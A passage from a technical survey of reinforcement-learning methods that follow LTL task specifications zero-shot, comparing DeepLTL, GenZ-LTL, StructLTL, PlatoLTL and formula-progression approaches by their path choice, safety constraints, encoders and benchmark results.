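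Discounting makes an early finish worth more than a late one, and the policy receives the later steps as input while it works on the first. It can therefore learn to take the shorter route on the line with two blue squares. Training also needs no distribution over formulas, because the policy receives any formula, however nested, as a list of things to reach and avoid.

A random three-step sequence is too hard for an untrained agent, so Jackermeier and Abate use a curriculum. In LetterWorld, the agent starts with single-step tasks with one letter to reach and one to avoid. Once it succeeds 95% of the time, the sets to reach and avoid grow to up to two assignments each. The next stage has two steps, and the last has three, with up to three assignments to avoid at each. The ZoneEnv curriculum starts with one or two colours to reach and nothing to avoid, then adds prohibitions, larger sets,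 and sequences that require the agent to stay in a zone. When they trained the LetterWorld agent on three-step sequences from the beginning, it learned more slowly and the results varied more between runs.

### Choosing among paths

When a user supplies a task, DeepLTL lists the reach-avoid sequences from the current automaton state, a set written ζ_q, and picks the one with the highest value:

σ* = argmax V(s, σ), over σ in ζ_q.

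The agent follows σ* until the automaton changes state, and DeepLTL then chooses another sequence from the new state. If two colours lead to the same automaton state, both are in A⁺ and the policy decides which to visit. V scores the whole sequence from the agent's current position, so DeepLTL does not need GCRL-LTL's second network for the later edges.

Given the rewards, V equals the discounted chance of completing the sequence minus the discounted chance of violating it. As Jackermeier and Abate point out, V is therefore a lower bound on the discounted chance of success. The path that maximises V may not be the one most likely to succeed.

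Discounting can lead DeepLTL to choose a faster path over a more reliable one. Suppose one path in LetterWorld always succeeds in 20 steps, while another succeeds in 10 steps 60% of the time and otherwise never finishes. With LetterWorld's discount factor of 0.94, the first is worth 0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29 and the second 0.6 × 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.32, so DeepLTL chooses the second. Speed matters less per step in ZoneEnv, where the discount factor is 0.998. A certain success in 200 steps is worth 0.67 there, and a 60% chance of success in 100 steps is worth 0.49, so DeepLTL chooses the certain success. Jackermeier and Abate chose this objective because they usually prefer a faster policy even if it is slightly less reliable. They describe a variant that uses eventual discounting to put reliability first, but did not test it.

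### Harmless departures from the path

The definition of A⁻ forbids too much. For the task F blue ∧ F green, which asks for both colours in either order, one path visits blue first. Green leads to a state off that path, so green goes into A₁⁻, and the robot would detour around a green zone it has to visit anyway.

DeepLTL therefore forbids only departures that are costly. Suppose the agent is on step i of a path and some assignment would take the automaton to a state q′ off the path. The assignment counts as a strict negative if

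V(s, rest of the path) − max V(s, σ′) ≥ λ,

where the maximum is over the sequences σ′ available from q′. Jackermeier and Abate set the threshold λ to 0.4 in all their experiments. If the rest of the path is worth 0.8 and "reach blue" alone is worth 0.9, the difference is −0.1 and green is allowed. Yellow in the running example stays forbidden, because no sequence leads from "fail" to acceptance. A lower λ keeps the agent closer to its path and a higher one gives it more freedom.

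The effect of a fixed threshold depends on the distance to the goal. In LetterWorld, a guaranteed success 20 steps away has a value of only 0.29. The alternative would need a value of −0.11 or less for the difference to reach the threshold of 0.4, and a negative value means that violation weighs more heavily than success. At that distance DeepLTL forbids almost nothing except dead ends, even if leaving the path would double the remaining work. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* drops the threshold and forbids only assignments that lead to a dead end or back to an earlier state on the path.

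### Deciding when to jump

For a task such as FG blue, the LDBA's jump appears in the sequence as a step with A⁺ = {ε}. When the chosen sequence begins with such a step, DeepLTL adds the jump to the agent's possible actions. The jump is one more option if the actions are discrete, while for continuous actions the network outputs a probability of jumping and a separate distribution over ordinary actions.

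DeepLTL blocks a jump that would immediately fail. For FG blue, the robot can jump only while it is in a blue zone, so it has to learn when to jump. A robot that jumps while crossing the edge at high speed will probably slide out of the zone.

Jackermeier and Abate measured how long the robot stayed in the target zone after jumping in ZoneEnv. For FG blue, it stayed an average of 563 steps with DeepLTL and 266 with GCRL-LTL, and DeepLTL also stayed longer on three harder tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GCRL-LTL, which has no jump action. Jackermeier and Abate counted its jump as happening when the robot first entered the zone, whereas DeepLTL could wait to jump until the robot had settled. Neither method was trained to stay forever. DeepLTL's results also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 136 steps for FG blue.

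### Results on tasks that end

Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL. They trained each method for 15 million steps in each of the three environments, with five random seeds, and then ran 500 test episodes per seed. The table gives results on seven of their sixteen complex tasks. Each cell shows the success rate, followed by the average number of steps in successful episodes.

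| Task | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld φ₄: b, d and f in order, with a different letter to avoid before each | 0.72 / 29 | 0.82 / 15 | 0.97 / 12 |
| LetterWorld φ₅: h, then i; touching a, b, c or d before h adds e, f and g in order | 0.44 / 32 | 1.00 / 26 | 1.00 / 9 |
| ZoneEnv φ₆: green, then yellow without touching blue in between; also magenta | 0.60 / 424 | 0.85 / 452 | 0.92 / 303 |
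| ZoneEnv φ₇: green, then yellow; also blue, but not before green | 0.14 / 417 | 0.85 / 451 | 0.91 / 300 |
| FlatWorld φ₁₃: orange, then magenta without touching red in between | 0.63 / 94 | 0.00 / – | 1.00 / 53 |
| FlatWorld φ₁₅: green and blue together, with yellow and orange forbidden until then; no green before magenta | 0.07 / 32 | 0.73 / 41 | 0.86 / 44 |
| FlatWorld φ₁₆: yellow, or else green and blue together and later orange; an earlier visit to blue adds magenta | 0.56 / 49 | 0.64 / 18 | 1.00 / 37 |

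DeepLTL had the highest success rate, or tied for it, on all sixteen tasks. In ZoneEnv its lead over GCRL-LTL was only 3 to 9 percentage points, and some of those differences are within the variation between seeds. The difference in speed is clearer, with DeepLTL needing 23% to 42% fewer steps on the six ZoneEnv tasks. On φ₅ it took about a third as many steps as GCRL-LTL, probably because it avoided the four letters that make the task longer.

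The step counts are misleading when success rates differ, because they exclude failed episodes. On φ₁₅, LTL2Action has the lowest average, 32 steps, but it finished only 7% of episodes, presumably the easiest. On φ₁₆, GCRL-LTL appears twice as fast as DeepLTL, with 18 steps against 37, but it finished only 64% of episodes. DeepLTL could be just as fast on those episodes and still average 37 steps overall if the others took about 71 steps each, which is plausible for harder starting positions. The published averages cannot show which method is faster on the same episodes.

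GCRL-LTL scored zero on φ₁₃ with every seed, so bad luck in training probably wasn't the cause. The red and magenta regions overlap in FlatWorld, which may have triggered GCRL-LTL's warning for red whenever the agent came close to magenta. For other FlatWorld averages, results differed widely between seeds. LTL2Action averaged 0.63 on φ₁₃ with a standard deviation of 0.50, which suggests that some of the five runs learned the task almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

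### Does seeing the whole path help?

The comparison with GCRL-LTL does not isolate the effect of seeing the whole path, because the two methods also differ in how they train, plan and handle avoidance. Jackermeier and Abate did not test a version of DeepLTL that sees only the next step.

A later experiment in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* comes closer to isolating the effect of foresight. It compared DeepLTL with the method of Guo and colleagues, whose policy sees one step at a time, in a version of ZoneEnv where all the green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one, so an early mistake can make the task impossible. On the three tasks designed to require foresight, DeepLTL succeeded in 88%, 89% and 78% of episodes, and the single-step method in 49%, 65% and 51%. The single-step method led by 1 to 8 points on each of the other five tasks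 and was faster on all eight. The two methods also differ in their training and in how they process observations, but those differences alone should not have put the single-step method so far behind on exactly the tasks that need foresight. The results also suggest that foresight has a drawback, since a policy that sees only one step is easier to train well.

### Tasks that never end

For endless tasks, Jackermeier and Abate counted how many times per episode the automaton visited an accepting state. LTL2Action cannot handle such tasks, so they compared DeepLTL only with GCRL-LTL. DeepLTL made more visits on all six patrol-like tasks. The largest gap was on ψ₁, a LetterWorld task in which the agent must repeatedly visit e and then f without touching a in between. DeepLTL averaged 17.84 visits and GCRL-LTL 6.74. A patrol repeats the same few moves, so a poor choice of square can add steps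 to every round. The advantage was smaller in ZoneEnv, where DeepLTL averaged 4.16 visits against 3.14 for a patrol between blue and green, and 1.71 against 1.31 when the patrol also included yellow and had to avoid magenta.

These counts measure how quickly the agent completes rounds within a limited time. They do not show that it would continue forever, which the formula requires.

### Longer lists, more colours and larger formulas

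Jackermeier and Abate trained the LetterWorld policy on sequences of at most three steps, then tested it on random lists of twelve letters to visit in order. It succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 93% for GCRL-LTL and 89% for LTL2Action. On tasks with six letters to reach and a different one to avoid before each, DeepLTL scored 95%, GCRL-LTL 62% and LTL2Action 13%. Reading the list backwards may help because the distant steps enter the summary early, so errors in encoding them may have little effect on the next move. The list also gets shorter as the agent works through it.

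Adding propositions hurt performance more. In versions of FlatWorld with 8, 12, 16 and 20 coloured regions, success generally fell as the number of colours rose, and the results varied more between seeds. Jackermeier and Abate attribute this to some runs never learning to reach one particular colour and then failing every task that includes it. An agent that never learned to reach one colour out of 20 would fail 15% of tasks that name three different colours to visit, even if it had mastered the other 19.

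The size of the automaton is a poor predictor of how hard a task is. One LetterWorld formula with eleven different letters produced an LDBA with 656 states, and DeepLTL satisfied it 98% of the time. On a much shorter formula, which required the agent to reach f while avoiding five other letters and then reach g, it succeeded only 82% of the time. Five letters occupy ten of the 49 squares, and the policy had never trained with more than three assignments to avoid at once. An earlier version of *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* also found that every method it tested succeeded less often as the number of things to avoid rose from one to five.

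### Too many paths

DeepLTL has to list every path before the agent first acts. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, which Jackermeier and Abate also co-wrote, shows that the number of paths can approach e × |Q|! if every automaton state has a transition to every other, where |Q| is the number of states. This is about 65 paths for four states and nearly 10 million for ten. For each path, the search may also have to check up to 2ⁿ assignments against each state, and the value function may have to score the result.

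Real automata have fewer connections than this, so the number of states does not predict running time well. In the same paper's tests, DeepLTL succeeded 98% of the time on a family of ZoneEnv tasks whose automata averaged 83 states, but on another family, whose automata averaged 28 states, it produced no action in ten minutes.

The tasks in the second family have a simple goal and five rules of the form "if you enter this zone, you must later visit one of those". Each rule can be pending or not, and the agent can trigger and satisfy the rules in many different orders. The sensible plan is often to avoid the trigger zones and go straight to the goal, but the search also lists all the other plans. A search that stopped early or explored only promising branches would be faster, though it might miss the best path.

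### When the chosen path is the wrong one

DeepLTL's choice of path depends on the accuracy of its value estimates. It trains V on random sequences of up to three steps in LetterWorld and two in FlatWorld, but at test time it uses V to rank sequences that may be much longer. Jackermeier and Abate report how often the agent succeeds, but not how accurate the values are. Choosing the path with the highest estimate makes errors more harmful because it favors paths whose values are overestimated, and the risk grows with the number of paths. The 98% success rate on the 656-state formula shows that the errors can be harmless, at least when many of the paths would work.

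DeepLTL can also get stuck with a bad choice of path, because it chooses again only when the automaton changes state. If the first step of the path is impossible, perhaps because the agent can't reach any zone of the required colour, the automaton may never change state and the agent will keep trying. Guo and colleagues criticise existing methods for this and add a time limit, after which their agent switches to another subgoal.

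Even with perfect estimates, following one path at a time can be worse than considering several together. Suppose a task offers two options, blue then green or magenta then yellow. The blue and magenta zones are each behind a door that is open half the time, and the agent cannot see whether a door is open until it gets there. Each path has a value of about 0.5. An agent that tried the second door after finding the first one closed would succeed 75% of the time. DeepLTL's agent would stay at the first door, because a closed door does not change the automaton state. Choosing again at regular intervals would help if V fell once the agent found the door closed. But the first choice would still value each path separately, so it would not take into account the advantage of starting with a door that is close to the other one.

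This rarely hurts performance in the test environments, because their layouts stay fixed during an episode and the agent can see most of what it needs from the start. It should hurt more where the agent has to explore, or where chance events can block a route after the agent has set out.

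## Changing what the policy is told about each step: safety limits, Boolean formulas and new symbols

DeepLTL's policy receives each step of a path as two sets of assignments, learns from a penalty of −1 to avoid violations, and needs a separate learned vector for every assignment. Three later systems still follow a path through the automaton but change what the policy receives. GenZ-LTL, from Guo and colleagues, gives the policy only the current step and treats avoidance as a constraint. StructLTL replaces the sets of assignments with Boolean formulas. PlatoLTL describes propositions by numbers such as coordinates, so the policy can pursue goals absent from training.

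### GenZ-LTL: a constraint instead of a penalty

Even when violations are penalized, the policy with the highest expected return may sometimes commit them. Suppose a ZoneEnv robot can reach blue in 100 steps by passing between two yellow zones, with a 5% chance of touching one halfway, or in 200 steps by going around them. With DeepLTL's rewards and ZoneEnv's discount factor of 0.998, the expected discounted return is 0.95 × 0.998¹⁰⁰ − 0.05 × 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.73 for the short route and 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67 for the detour. The best policy under these rewards therefore takes the short route and violates the task 5% of the time.

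Guo and colleagues use separate signals for progress and safety. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the current step and 0 otherwise. The safety signal, h, is 1 when the agent is somewhere forbidden and −1 otherwise. One value function, V_r, estimates the discounted reward. Another, V_h, estimates the highest value of h that the agent will meet from its current state onwards, so a single violation raises it to 1 however much reward the agent collects. They train the policy to maximise V_r(s) subject to V_h(s) ≤ 0 in every state from which a safe route exists, and to make V_h as low as possible in the other states. The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a control-theory method for finding the states from which a system can stay safe.

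The states that have a safe route are not known in advance, so the algorithm trains another network to output a weight λ(s), called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains the policy to maximise, roughly, V_r − λ(s)V_h. The weight grows in states where the policy violates the constraint and shrinks where the policy satisfies it. The penalty can therefore be large for a robot close to a yellow zone and almost zero for one on open ground.

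Guo and colleagues call this a hard constraint, but the trained version allows some risk of violation. The network for V_h learns from sampled trajectories, so if a fraction p of them end in a violation, it learns an average of about 2p − 1, which is below zero whenever p is less than one half. The short route between the yellow zones, with p = 0.05, would satisfy the constraint with a value of −0.9. In practice the constraint probably works because it applies to each state separately. As the robot drifts towards a yellow zone, p rises, and the constraint takes effect once a collision is more likely than not, when there may still be room to turn.

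Training needs neither formulas nor a curriculum. Each step consists of an assignment to reach and a set to avoid. The program draws one step at random and draws another as soon as the agent completes it. The episode ends when the agent commits a violation or runs out of time.

### Two readings instead of a list of colours

GenZ-LTL also simplifies the policy's observations. In ZoneEnv, the robot has a separate lidar reading for each colour, which gives the distance to the nearest zone of that colour along each beam. GenZ-LTL passes the policy only two readings, one for the colour it must reach and one for all the colours it must avoid. The second takes the shortest distance to any of those colours along each beam, so if yellow is 1.5 units away and magenta 0.9, the combined reading is 0.9. The policy gets no reading for colours that do not matter for the current step. In LetterWorld, GenZ-LTL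 similarly marks every square "reach", "avoid" or "neutral".

The policy then needs no separate description of the step, because the readings contain it. Guo and colleagues consider the alternative of a list of bits, one for each proposition and one for each assignment. This list has 4 + 2⁴ = 20 bits for four propositions and 10 + 2¹⁰ = 1,034 for ten.

GenZ-LTL's policy also works with colours that did not appear in training. It completed 96% of a set of reach-avoid tasks with the four original colours, and 94%, 91% and 93% with six, eight and ten colours. Violation rates were 2% to 3% throughout. DeepLTL cannot handle new colours because it has no vectors for them, for example when a user replaces blue with red.

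This works only if each proposition has its own part of the observation, all the parts have the same form, and there is a sensible way to merge them. Propositions about coloured zones, which the robot observes through lidar, meet these conditions, but a proposition about the robot's speed does not. Guo and colleagues say that adapting to new propositions of that kind remains an open problem.

### Giving up on a step

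When several steps would make progress, GenZ-LTL picks the one with the highest V_r − λV_h. It then sets a time limit somewhat longer than the longest time any step took at the end of training. If the agent runs out of time, GenZ-LTL marks that step as unreachable and tries the best remaining one. In the earlier two-door example, this would send the agent to the second door after it found the first closed.

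Guo and colleagues tested this with the formula ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta). They placed non-overlapping blue and green zones near the robot and magenta further away. The other methods usually got stuck trying to reach an overlap that did not exist, while GenZ-LTL could switch to magenta. If every option times out, GenZ-LTL reports failure, even though the task may have been possible before an earlier step closed off the route.

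The ranking accounts for only the next step, so GenZ-LTL can choose the wrong branch as well as the wrong place. In the earlier example, "visit blue or magenta, then green", it would choose blue because blue is easier to reach, even though the path through magenta is more likely to succeed.

### How GenZ-LTL compared with the others

Guo and colleagues ran eight tasks in each of LetterWorld and ZoneEnv. Half came from DeepLTL's experiments, and the other half were longer and had more prohibitions. Each cell of the table gives the success rate, the violation rate and the average number of steps in successful episodes. "Automaton embeddings" refers to the method Yalcinkaya and colleagues introduced in 2024.

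| Tasks | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | Automaton embeddings | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, from DeepLTL | 87% / 3% / 16 | 87% / 0% / 8 | 90% / 4% / 18 | 98% / 0% / 7 |
| LetterWorld, harder | 65% / 11% / 19 | 76% / 1% / 11 | 82% / 7% / 24 | 95% / 0% / 10 |
| ZoneEnv, from DeepLTL | 88% / 5% / 305 | 91% / 4% / 220 | 94% / 4% / 270 | 99% / 1% / 255 |
| ZoneEnv, harder | 70% / 9% / 606 | 87% / 3% / 505 | 70% / 0% / 647 | 98% / 1% / 409 |

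GenZ-LTL had the highest success rate in every group. DeepLTL was faster on the easier ZoneEnv tasks, whose sequences of steps are short enough to have appeared in its training, but slower on the harder ones.

The LetterWorld figures understate what DeepLTL can do. On the task of reaching b, d and f in order with a letter to avoid before each, DeepLTL scored 81% in Guo and colleagues' tests but 97% in Jackermeier and Abate's own. On the task of reaching h and then i, it scored 89% and 100% respectively. GenZ-LTL scored 96% and 98% on the two tasks, so its advantage disappears against the original figures. Jackermeier and Abate sampled actions from the policy's distribution, whereas Guo and colleagues made the policy deterministic. A deterministic policy on a grid can move back and forth between two squares forever. On the first task, DeepLTL violated the formula in only 1% of episodes, so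 nearly all its failures came from running out of time. Guo and colleagues reply that random actions can complete a task by luck, and they found that sampling raised DeepLTL's violation rate along with its success rate. That is a good reason to prefer deterministic policies where violations are dangerous, but the 81% is still weak evidence of how well DeepLTL plans.

The evidence on safety is clearest for endless tasks, where the agent has many more chances to make a mistake. In one ZoneEnv task, the agent had to patrol between blue and green zones while avoiding yellow and magenta ones, in episodes ten times as long as those in training. GenZ-LTL violated the formula in 7% of episodes, compared with 39% for DeepLTL and 37% for GCRL-LTL. GenZ-LTL also visited an accepting state 55 times on average, compared with 30 for each of the other two.

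The largest gap appeared when Guo and colleagues replaced the ZoneEnv robot with a four-legged one with eight joints to control. GenZ-LTL completed 93% of the harder tasks and DeepLTL none. But DeepLTL violated the formula in only 10% of those episodes, which suggests that it mostly failed to learn to walk. Both methods used networks sized for the simpler robot, so the test measures how well they learn to control a difficult body more than how well they follow a specification.

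### One formula for many assignments

DeepLTL lists every assignment that triggers a transition, even when the transition depends on only a few propositions. Suppose zones can overlap, and a step requires the agent to be in blue or green and not in yellow, written (blue ∨ green) ∧ ¬yellow. With three propositions there are 2³ = 8 assignments, and three of them meet the condition: {blue}, {green} and {blue, green}. Adding magenta zones to the environment doubles the list to six entries, because each of the three can occur with or without magenta. With ten propositions, the list contains 384 of the 1,024 assignments, although the formula is still the same.

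Two papers share the title *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* and the idea of giving the policy such formulas. The later one, from February 2026, presents StructLTL. It finds the formulas with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard tool for simplifying digital circuits. The algorithm looks for assignments that differ in only one proposition. Both {blue} and {blue, green} meet the condition, so with blue true and yellow false, green makes no difference and the algorithm drops it, which leaves "blue and not yellow". Merging {green} with {blue, green} gives "green and not yellow" in the same way. The result is

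(blue ∧ ¬yellow) ∨ (green ∧ ¬yellow).

This formula is in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of clauses, each of which is an "and" of propositions or their negations. The program also needs information about which assignments can occur, and it uses this to shorten the formulas further. If an agent can never be in regions A and B at once, "region A and not region B" can be shortened to "region A".

When the formula to reach contains an "or", StructLTL makes a separate sequence for each clause and uses the value function to choose between them. The policy therefore never has to decide by itself between, for example, blue and green.

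The encoder follows the structure of the formula. Every proposition has a learned vector e, and a negated proposition's vector first passes through an extra layer. The network adds up the vectors in each clause and transforms the sum, then adds up the clauses and transforms that sum:

z = f_∨(Σ f_∧(Σ Π(e))),

where Π is the extra layer for negated propositions and does nothing to the others, and f_∧ and f_∨ are small networks. What the policy learns about "crate" on its own is therefore available when it meets "crate and vase".

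StructLTL still gives the policy the whole sequence, but it replaces DeepLTL's GRU with attention. The network scores every step by comparing its vector with the current step's vector, then subtracts a fixed penalty for each step of distance so that nearby steps count for more. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and adds the weighted combination of the vectors to the current step's vector.

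### What the formulas improved

The earlier paper *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* tested a simpler version on a chessboard. The agent is a white king among a black queen, rook, knight, bishop and pawn. Each black piece has a proposition named after it, which is true on the piece's square and on every square it attacks, so several propositions are often true at once. This version picked formulas from prepared templates and encoded them with a graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a diagram. It beat DeepLTL by 83% to 69% and 74% to 67% on two sets of tasks, and the two methods were within three points on the other five. The gains on endless tasks were larger but varied widely between training runs.

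The difference was clearer in the simulated warehouse with crates and vases. On the five tasks with the most complicated combinations of propositions, StructLTL succeeded in 84% to 97% of episodes and DeepLTL in 52% to 67%. Their success rates were closer on the simpler tasks, and DeepLTL had the higher rate on one of them, 88% compared with 80%.

On the three tasks with unfamiliar combinations of three conditions, where DeepLTL had scored at most 12%, StructLTL scored 96%, 89% and 77%. This is the best evidence that the encoder reuses what it has learned. The encoder's architecture matters as well as the formulas. When *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* replaced the new encoder with a graph network, the agent learned quickly at first, but its performance did not remain stable.

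Finding the shortest formula can take exponential time in the number of propositions. In the warehouse it took at most 13 milliseconds, compared with about 400 for building the automaton, and the program does it only once per task. But the warehouse has only five propositions, so these timings are weak evidence of how long it would take in an environment with twenty.

### PlatoLTL: propositions with parameters

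A robot arm may have to carry a cube to any point above a table, and there are too many points to give each its own proposition. Even dividing each of the three coordinates into 20 intervals gives 8,000 propositions, each with its own vector to learn. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses predicates, which are propositions with blanks for numbers. For example, pos(x, y, z) is true when the gripper is at the point (x, y, z), and has(obj) is true when it holds the object obj. Each predicate has a small network that turns the numbers into a vector, which replaces the learned proposition vector in StructLTL. Two points a centimetre apart get similar vectors, so what the policy learns about one carries over to the other.

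The new symbols that PlatoLTL can handle are therefore new values of familiar predicates. A policy trained with "be at this position" can aim for a position it has never visited, but it would need more training to follow "be moving slowly". GenZ-LTL instead relies on a sensor that already separates the colours, and then discards their names. In one of PlatoLTL's environments, a four-legged robot has a single lidar that returns the distance and colour of the nearest zone in each direction. The user specifies a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, and the policy learns to match it to the colours the lidar returns.

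Cloete and colleagues compared this with dividing the parameters into intervals and with two ways of feeding them in alongside the observations. PlatoLTL succeeded in 95% to almost 100% of episodes with the four-legged robot, depending on the task, and in 86% to almost 100% in a grid world with a radiation field. The alternatives generally did much worse. Intervals came closest in the grid world, where each interval is exactly one square.

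### Guiding the robot to its first success

Better vectors were not enough for the robot arm. An untrained arm almost never picks up the right cube and brings it to the right point at the right angle, so it never receives a reward to learn from. Cloete and colleagues add a reward for getting closer. They define a score Φ(s) that rises as the agent approaches what it must reach and falls as it approaches what it must avoid, and they add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every move. Over an episode the discounted extras are

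(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

Every term except −Φ₀ cancels if Φ is set to 0 at the end of the episode. Since Φ₀ depends only on where the agent starts, the extra reward cannot change which policy is best. The extra reward can therefore be crude, and for has(obj) it is enough to base it on the distance between the gripper and the object.

Scoring a combination of predicates by whichever is furthest from being met can fail. If the arm must hold a cube at a given point, this score draws the gripper to a spot between the cube and the target, where it meets neither condition. The designer therefore marks predicates as persistent if they usually stay true while the agent works on the others. A cube in the gripper moves with it, so has(obj) is persistent and pos(x, y, z) is not. With this marking, the score guides the arm to grasp the cube and then carry it to the target.

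With this guidance, success rates for the robot arm rose from near zero to between 76% and 97%. Success rates reached 84% to 96% in an environment where two drones must often be in different places at the same time. The four-legged robot and the grid world gained little or nothing, because their agents could already find the goals by chance. In the main comparison, the alternative ways of feeding in parameters did not receive the extra reward, so the robot-arm results show that the guidance was necessary but do not show whether PlatoLTL's vectors were also necessary. Cloete and colleagues also note that it may be hard to write a useful score for a complicated predicate.

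The comparison excludes GenZ-LTL's simplified observations because they do not work here. Two lidar readings can be merged by taking the shorter distance, but there is no obvious way to merge "holding the red cube" and "gripper at this point" into one "reach" reading.

### One step or the whole sequence

Guo and colleagues say they could extend GenZ-LTL to whole sequences but argue that this would do more harm than good. A policy trained on short sequences may fail on longer ones, and covering the long ones takes a lot of training because there are so many. With four colours that never overlap, a step can require any one colour and forbid any subset of the other three. This gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible steps, about 1,000 sequences of two steps and 33,000 of three. Jackermeier and Abate argue that a policy needs to know the later steps to choose well at the current one.

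The strongest evidence for lookahead comes from the version of ZoneEnv in which entering a purple zone makes all the green zones disappear. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* reports success rates on four tasks where the robot must reach green before entering purple, or avoid purple altogether.

| Task | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple and green, in either order | 51% | 90% | 95% |
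| Purple or red, then green | 49% | 77% | 95% |
| Yellow, then green, with no red before yellow; also purple | 25% | 58% | 84% |
| Red, then yellow, then green, with no red between yellow and green; also purple | 13% | 47% | 81% |

GenZ-LTL's results are almost exactly what choosing at random would give. The robot chooses between purple and a harmless colour once in each of the first two tasks, twice in the third and three times in the fourth, so random choices would succeed in 50%, 50%, 25% and 12.5% of episodes. The robot presumably goes to whichever zone is easier to reach, which is purple about half the time.

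The formulas don't specify what purple does. A user who knew its effect could add ¬purple U green, which would require the robot to avoid purple until it reached green. Lookahead is needed when the environment links the steps in a way the specification omits. GenZ-LTL's simplified observations would make such a link hard to learn in any case, because a policy that sees only "reach" and "avoid" cannot distinguish purple from other colours.

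On tasks without such links, showing the policy only one step does no harm, but it does not seem to be the source of GenZ-LTL's high success rates. On the five tasks in the same environment that were not designed to need foresight, GenZ-LTL averaged 96%. Without the simplified observations it averaged 91%, about the same as DeepLTL's 92%. StructLTL, which receives the whole sequence and has no simplified observations, also averaged 96%. A single-step policy is therefore a good choice where the sensors allow the simplification, but in environments like the warehouse, where they do not, it loses foresight for little benefit.

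Results on long tasks give only limited support for showing the policy one step at a time. DeepLTL gets worse as sequences grow longer than those it trained on, while GenZ-LTL largely does not. But StructLTL trained on sequences of at most two steps and still had high success rates on sequences of up to twelve, possibly because its attention gives distant steps little weight. The designer chooses how sharply the weight falls with distance. If the steps otherwise score equally, the next step gets about 61% of the current step's weight in ZoneEnv but only 0.7% in the warehouse. The warehouse policy is therefore close to a single-step one unless training gives later steps much higher scores.

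Lookahead should produce shorter routes, but the evidence conflicts. For the task of visiting green before blue, and yellow at some point after green, Guo and colleagues found that DeepLTL needed 328 steps and GenZ-LTL 380. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* reports 276 and 179 respectively for the same task with different colours. The papers used different code and amounts of training, which evidently affected the step counts more than lookahead did.

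Knowing the next step also helps less when the agent cannot see where to carry it out. Guo and colleagues limited the agent's view to half of the environment and found that GenZ-LTL had higher success rates and fewer violations than DeepLTL. GenZ-LTL was also ahead with a full view, so this result does not show that the limited view was the reason. A limited view should remove the benefit of choosing the blue zone nearest to green, but not the benefit of knowing to leave purple until last, which does not depend on where the zones are.

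## Conditioning on the formula: LTL2Action and automata labelled with formulas

A policy that follows a path through the automaton needs a program to find that path, and for some tasks the search takes too long. The policy can instead take the LTL formula as its goal. The formula covers every way of completing the task, so nobody has to choose a path in advance, and a few rewriting rules update it as the agent makes progress.

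### Rewriting the formula after each label

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, proposed LTL as a language for teaching many tasks to one agent. Their method relies on progression, a procedure from automated planning that takes a formula and a label and returns a formula for what remains to be done. If a is the set of propositions true at the moment, the rules are:

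- prog(a, p) is true if the proposition p is in a, and false otherwise.
- prog(a, ¬α) = ¬prog(a, α)
- prog(a, α ∧ β) = prog(a, α) ∧ prog(a, β), and likewise for ∨.
- prog(a, X α) = α
- prog(a, α U β) = prog(a, β) ∨ (prog(a, α) ∧ (α U β))

The rule for "until" has two parts because there are two ways to satisfy α U β. Either β holds now, or α holds now and α U β holds from the next step. A sequence of labels satisfies a formula exactly when the labels after the first satisfy the progressed formula.

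In the running example, let ψ stand for ¬yellow U green. The whole task is then φ = ¬yellow U (blue ∧ ψ). A blank label makes blue false and ¬yellow true, so φ progresses to false ∨ (true ∧ φ), which is φ again. Yellow makes both parts false, and the task has failed. For blue, the rule gives

prog({blue}, φ) = (true ∧ ψ) ∨ (true ∧ φ) = ψ ∨ φ,

or (¬yellow U green) ∨ φ. Any sequence that satisfies φ avoids yellow until blue and then until green, so it also satisfies ψ. The "∨ φ" therefore adds nothing, and the remaining task is just ¬yellow U green.

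The extra part is not always redundant. In ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)), the thing to avoid changes from a to c after the agent reaches b. Reaching b leaves (¬c U d) ∨ (¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d))). If the agent then touches c, only the left half becomes false. This returns the agent to the start of the task, where it can still succeed by visiting b again and then d. "Until" allows this second attempt, although many readers of the original formula would expect touching c to fail the task.

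LPOPL, the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, learns a separate value function for every formula that progression can produce from the training tasks. The tasks "blue, then green" and "magenta, then green" both progress to "green", so together they need three functions. After each move, LPOPL updates all the functions, whichever task the agent is pursuing, because it can use progression to work out how the move would have changed each formula.

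On ten tasks in a Minecraft-like grid, LPOPL learned 27 value functions and reached the best possible results. A hierarchical method with eight subtask policies learned about as fast at first but converged to longer routes. Toro Icarte and colleagues also rewrote the tasks to remove unnecessary ordering, such as having to collect wood before grass, which raised the best achievable reward by 8%.

The number of value functions can grow exponentially with the length of a formula, although Toro Icarte and colleagues did not see this in practice. LPOPL also has no value function for a formula outside its set until it trains one.

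### Networks wired like the formula

In *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020) train one small recurrent network for each operator and each proposition, then connect copies of these networks to match the structure of the formula. This makes it possible to run new formulas without more training. In the running example, a copy of the "until" network is at the top, connected to a "not" network and an "and" network, and so on down to the networks for the colours. Both "until" copies use the same weights. At each step, every small network exchanges information with its neighbours above and below, and the top one determines the action.

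This method keeps the formula fixed throughout the episode instead of using progression, so its recurrent networks have to store which parts the agent has completed. When Kuo and colleagues removed this memory, success on one set of tasks fell from 97% to 1%.

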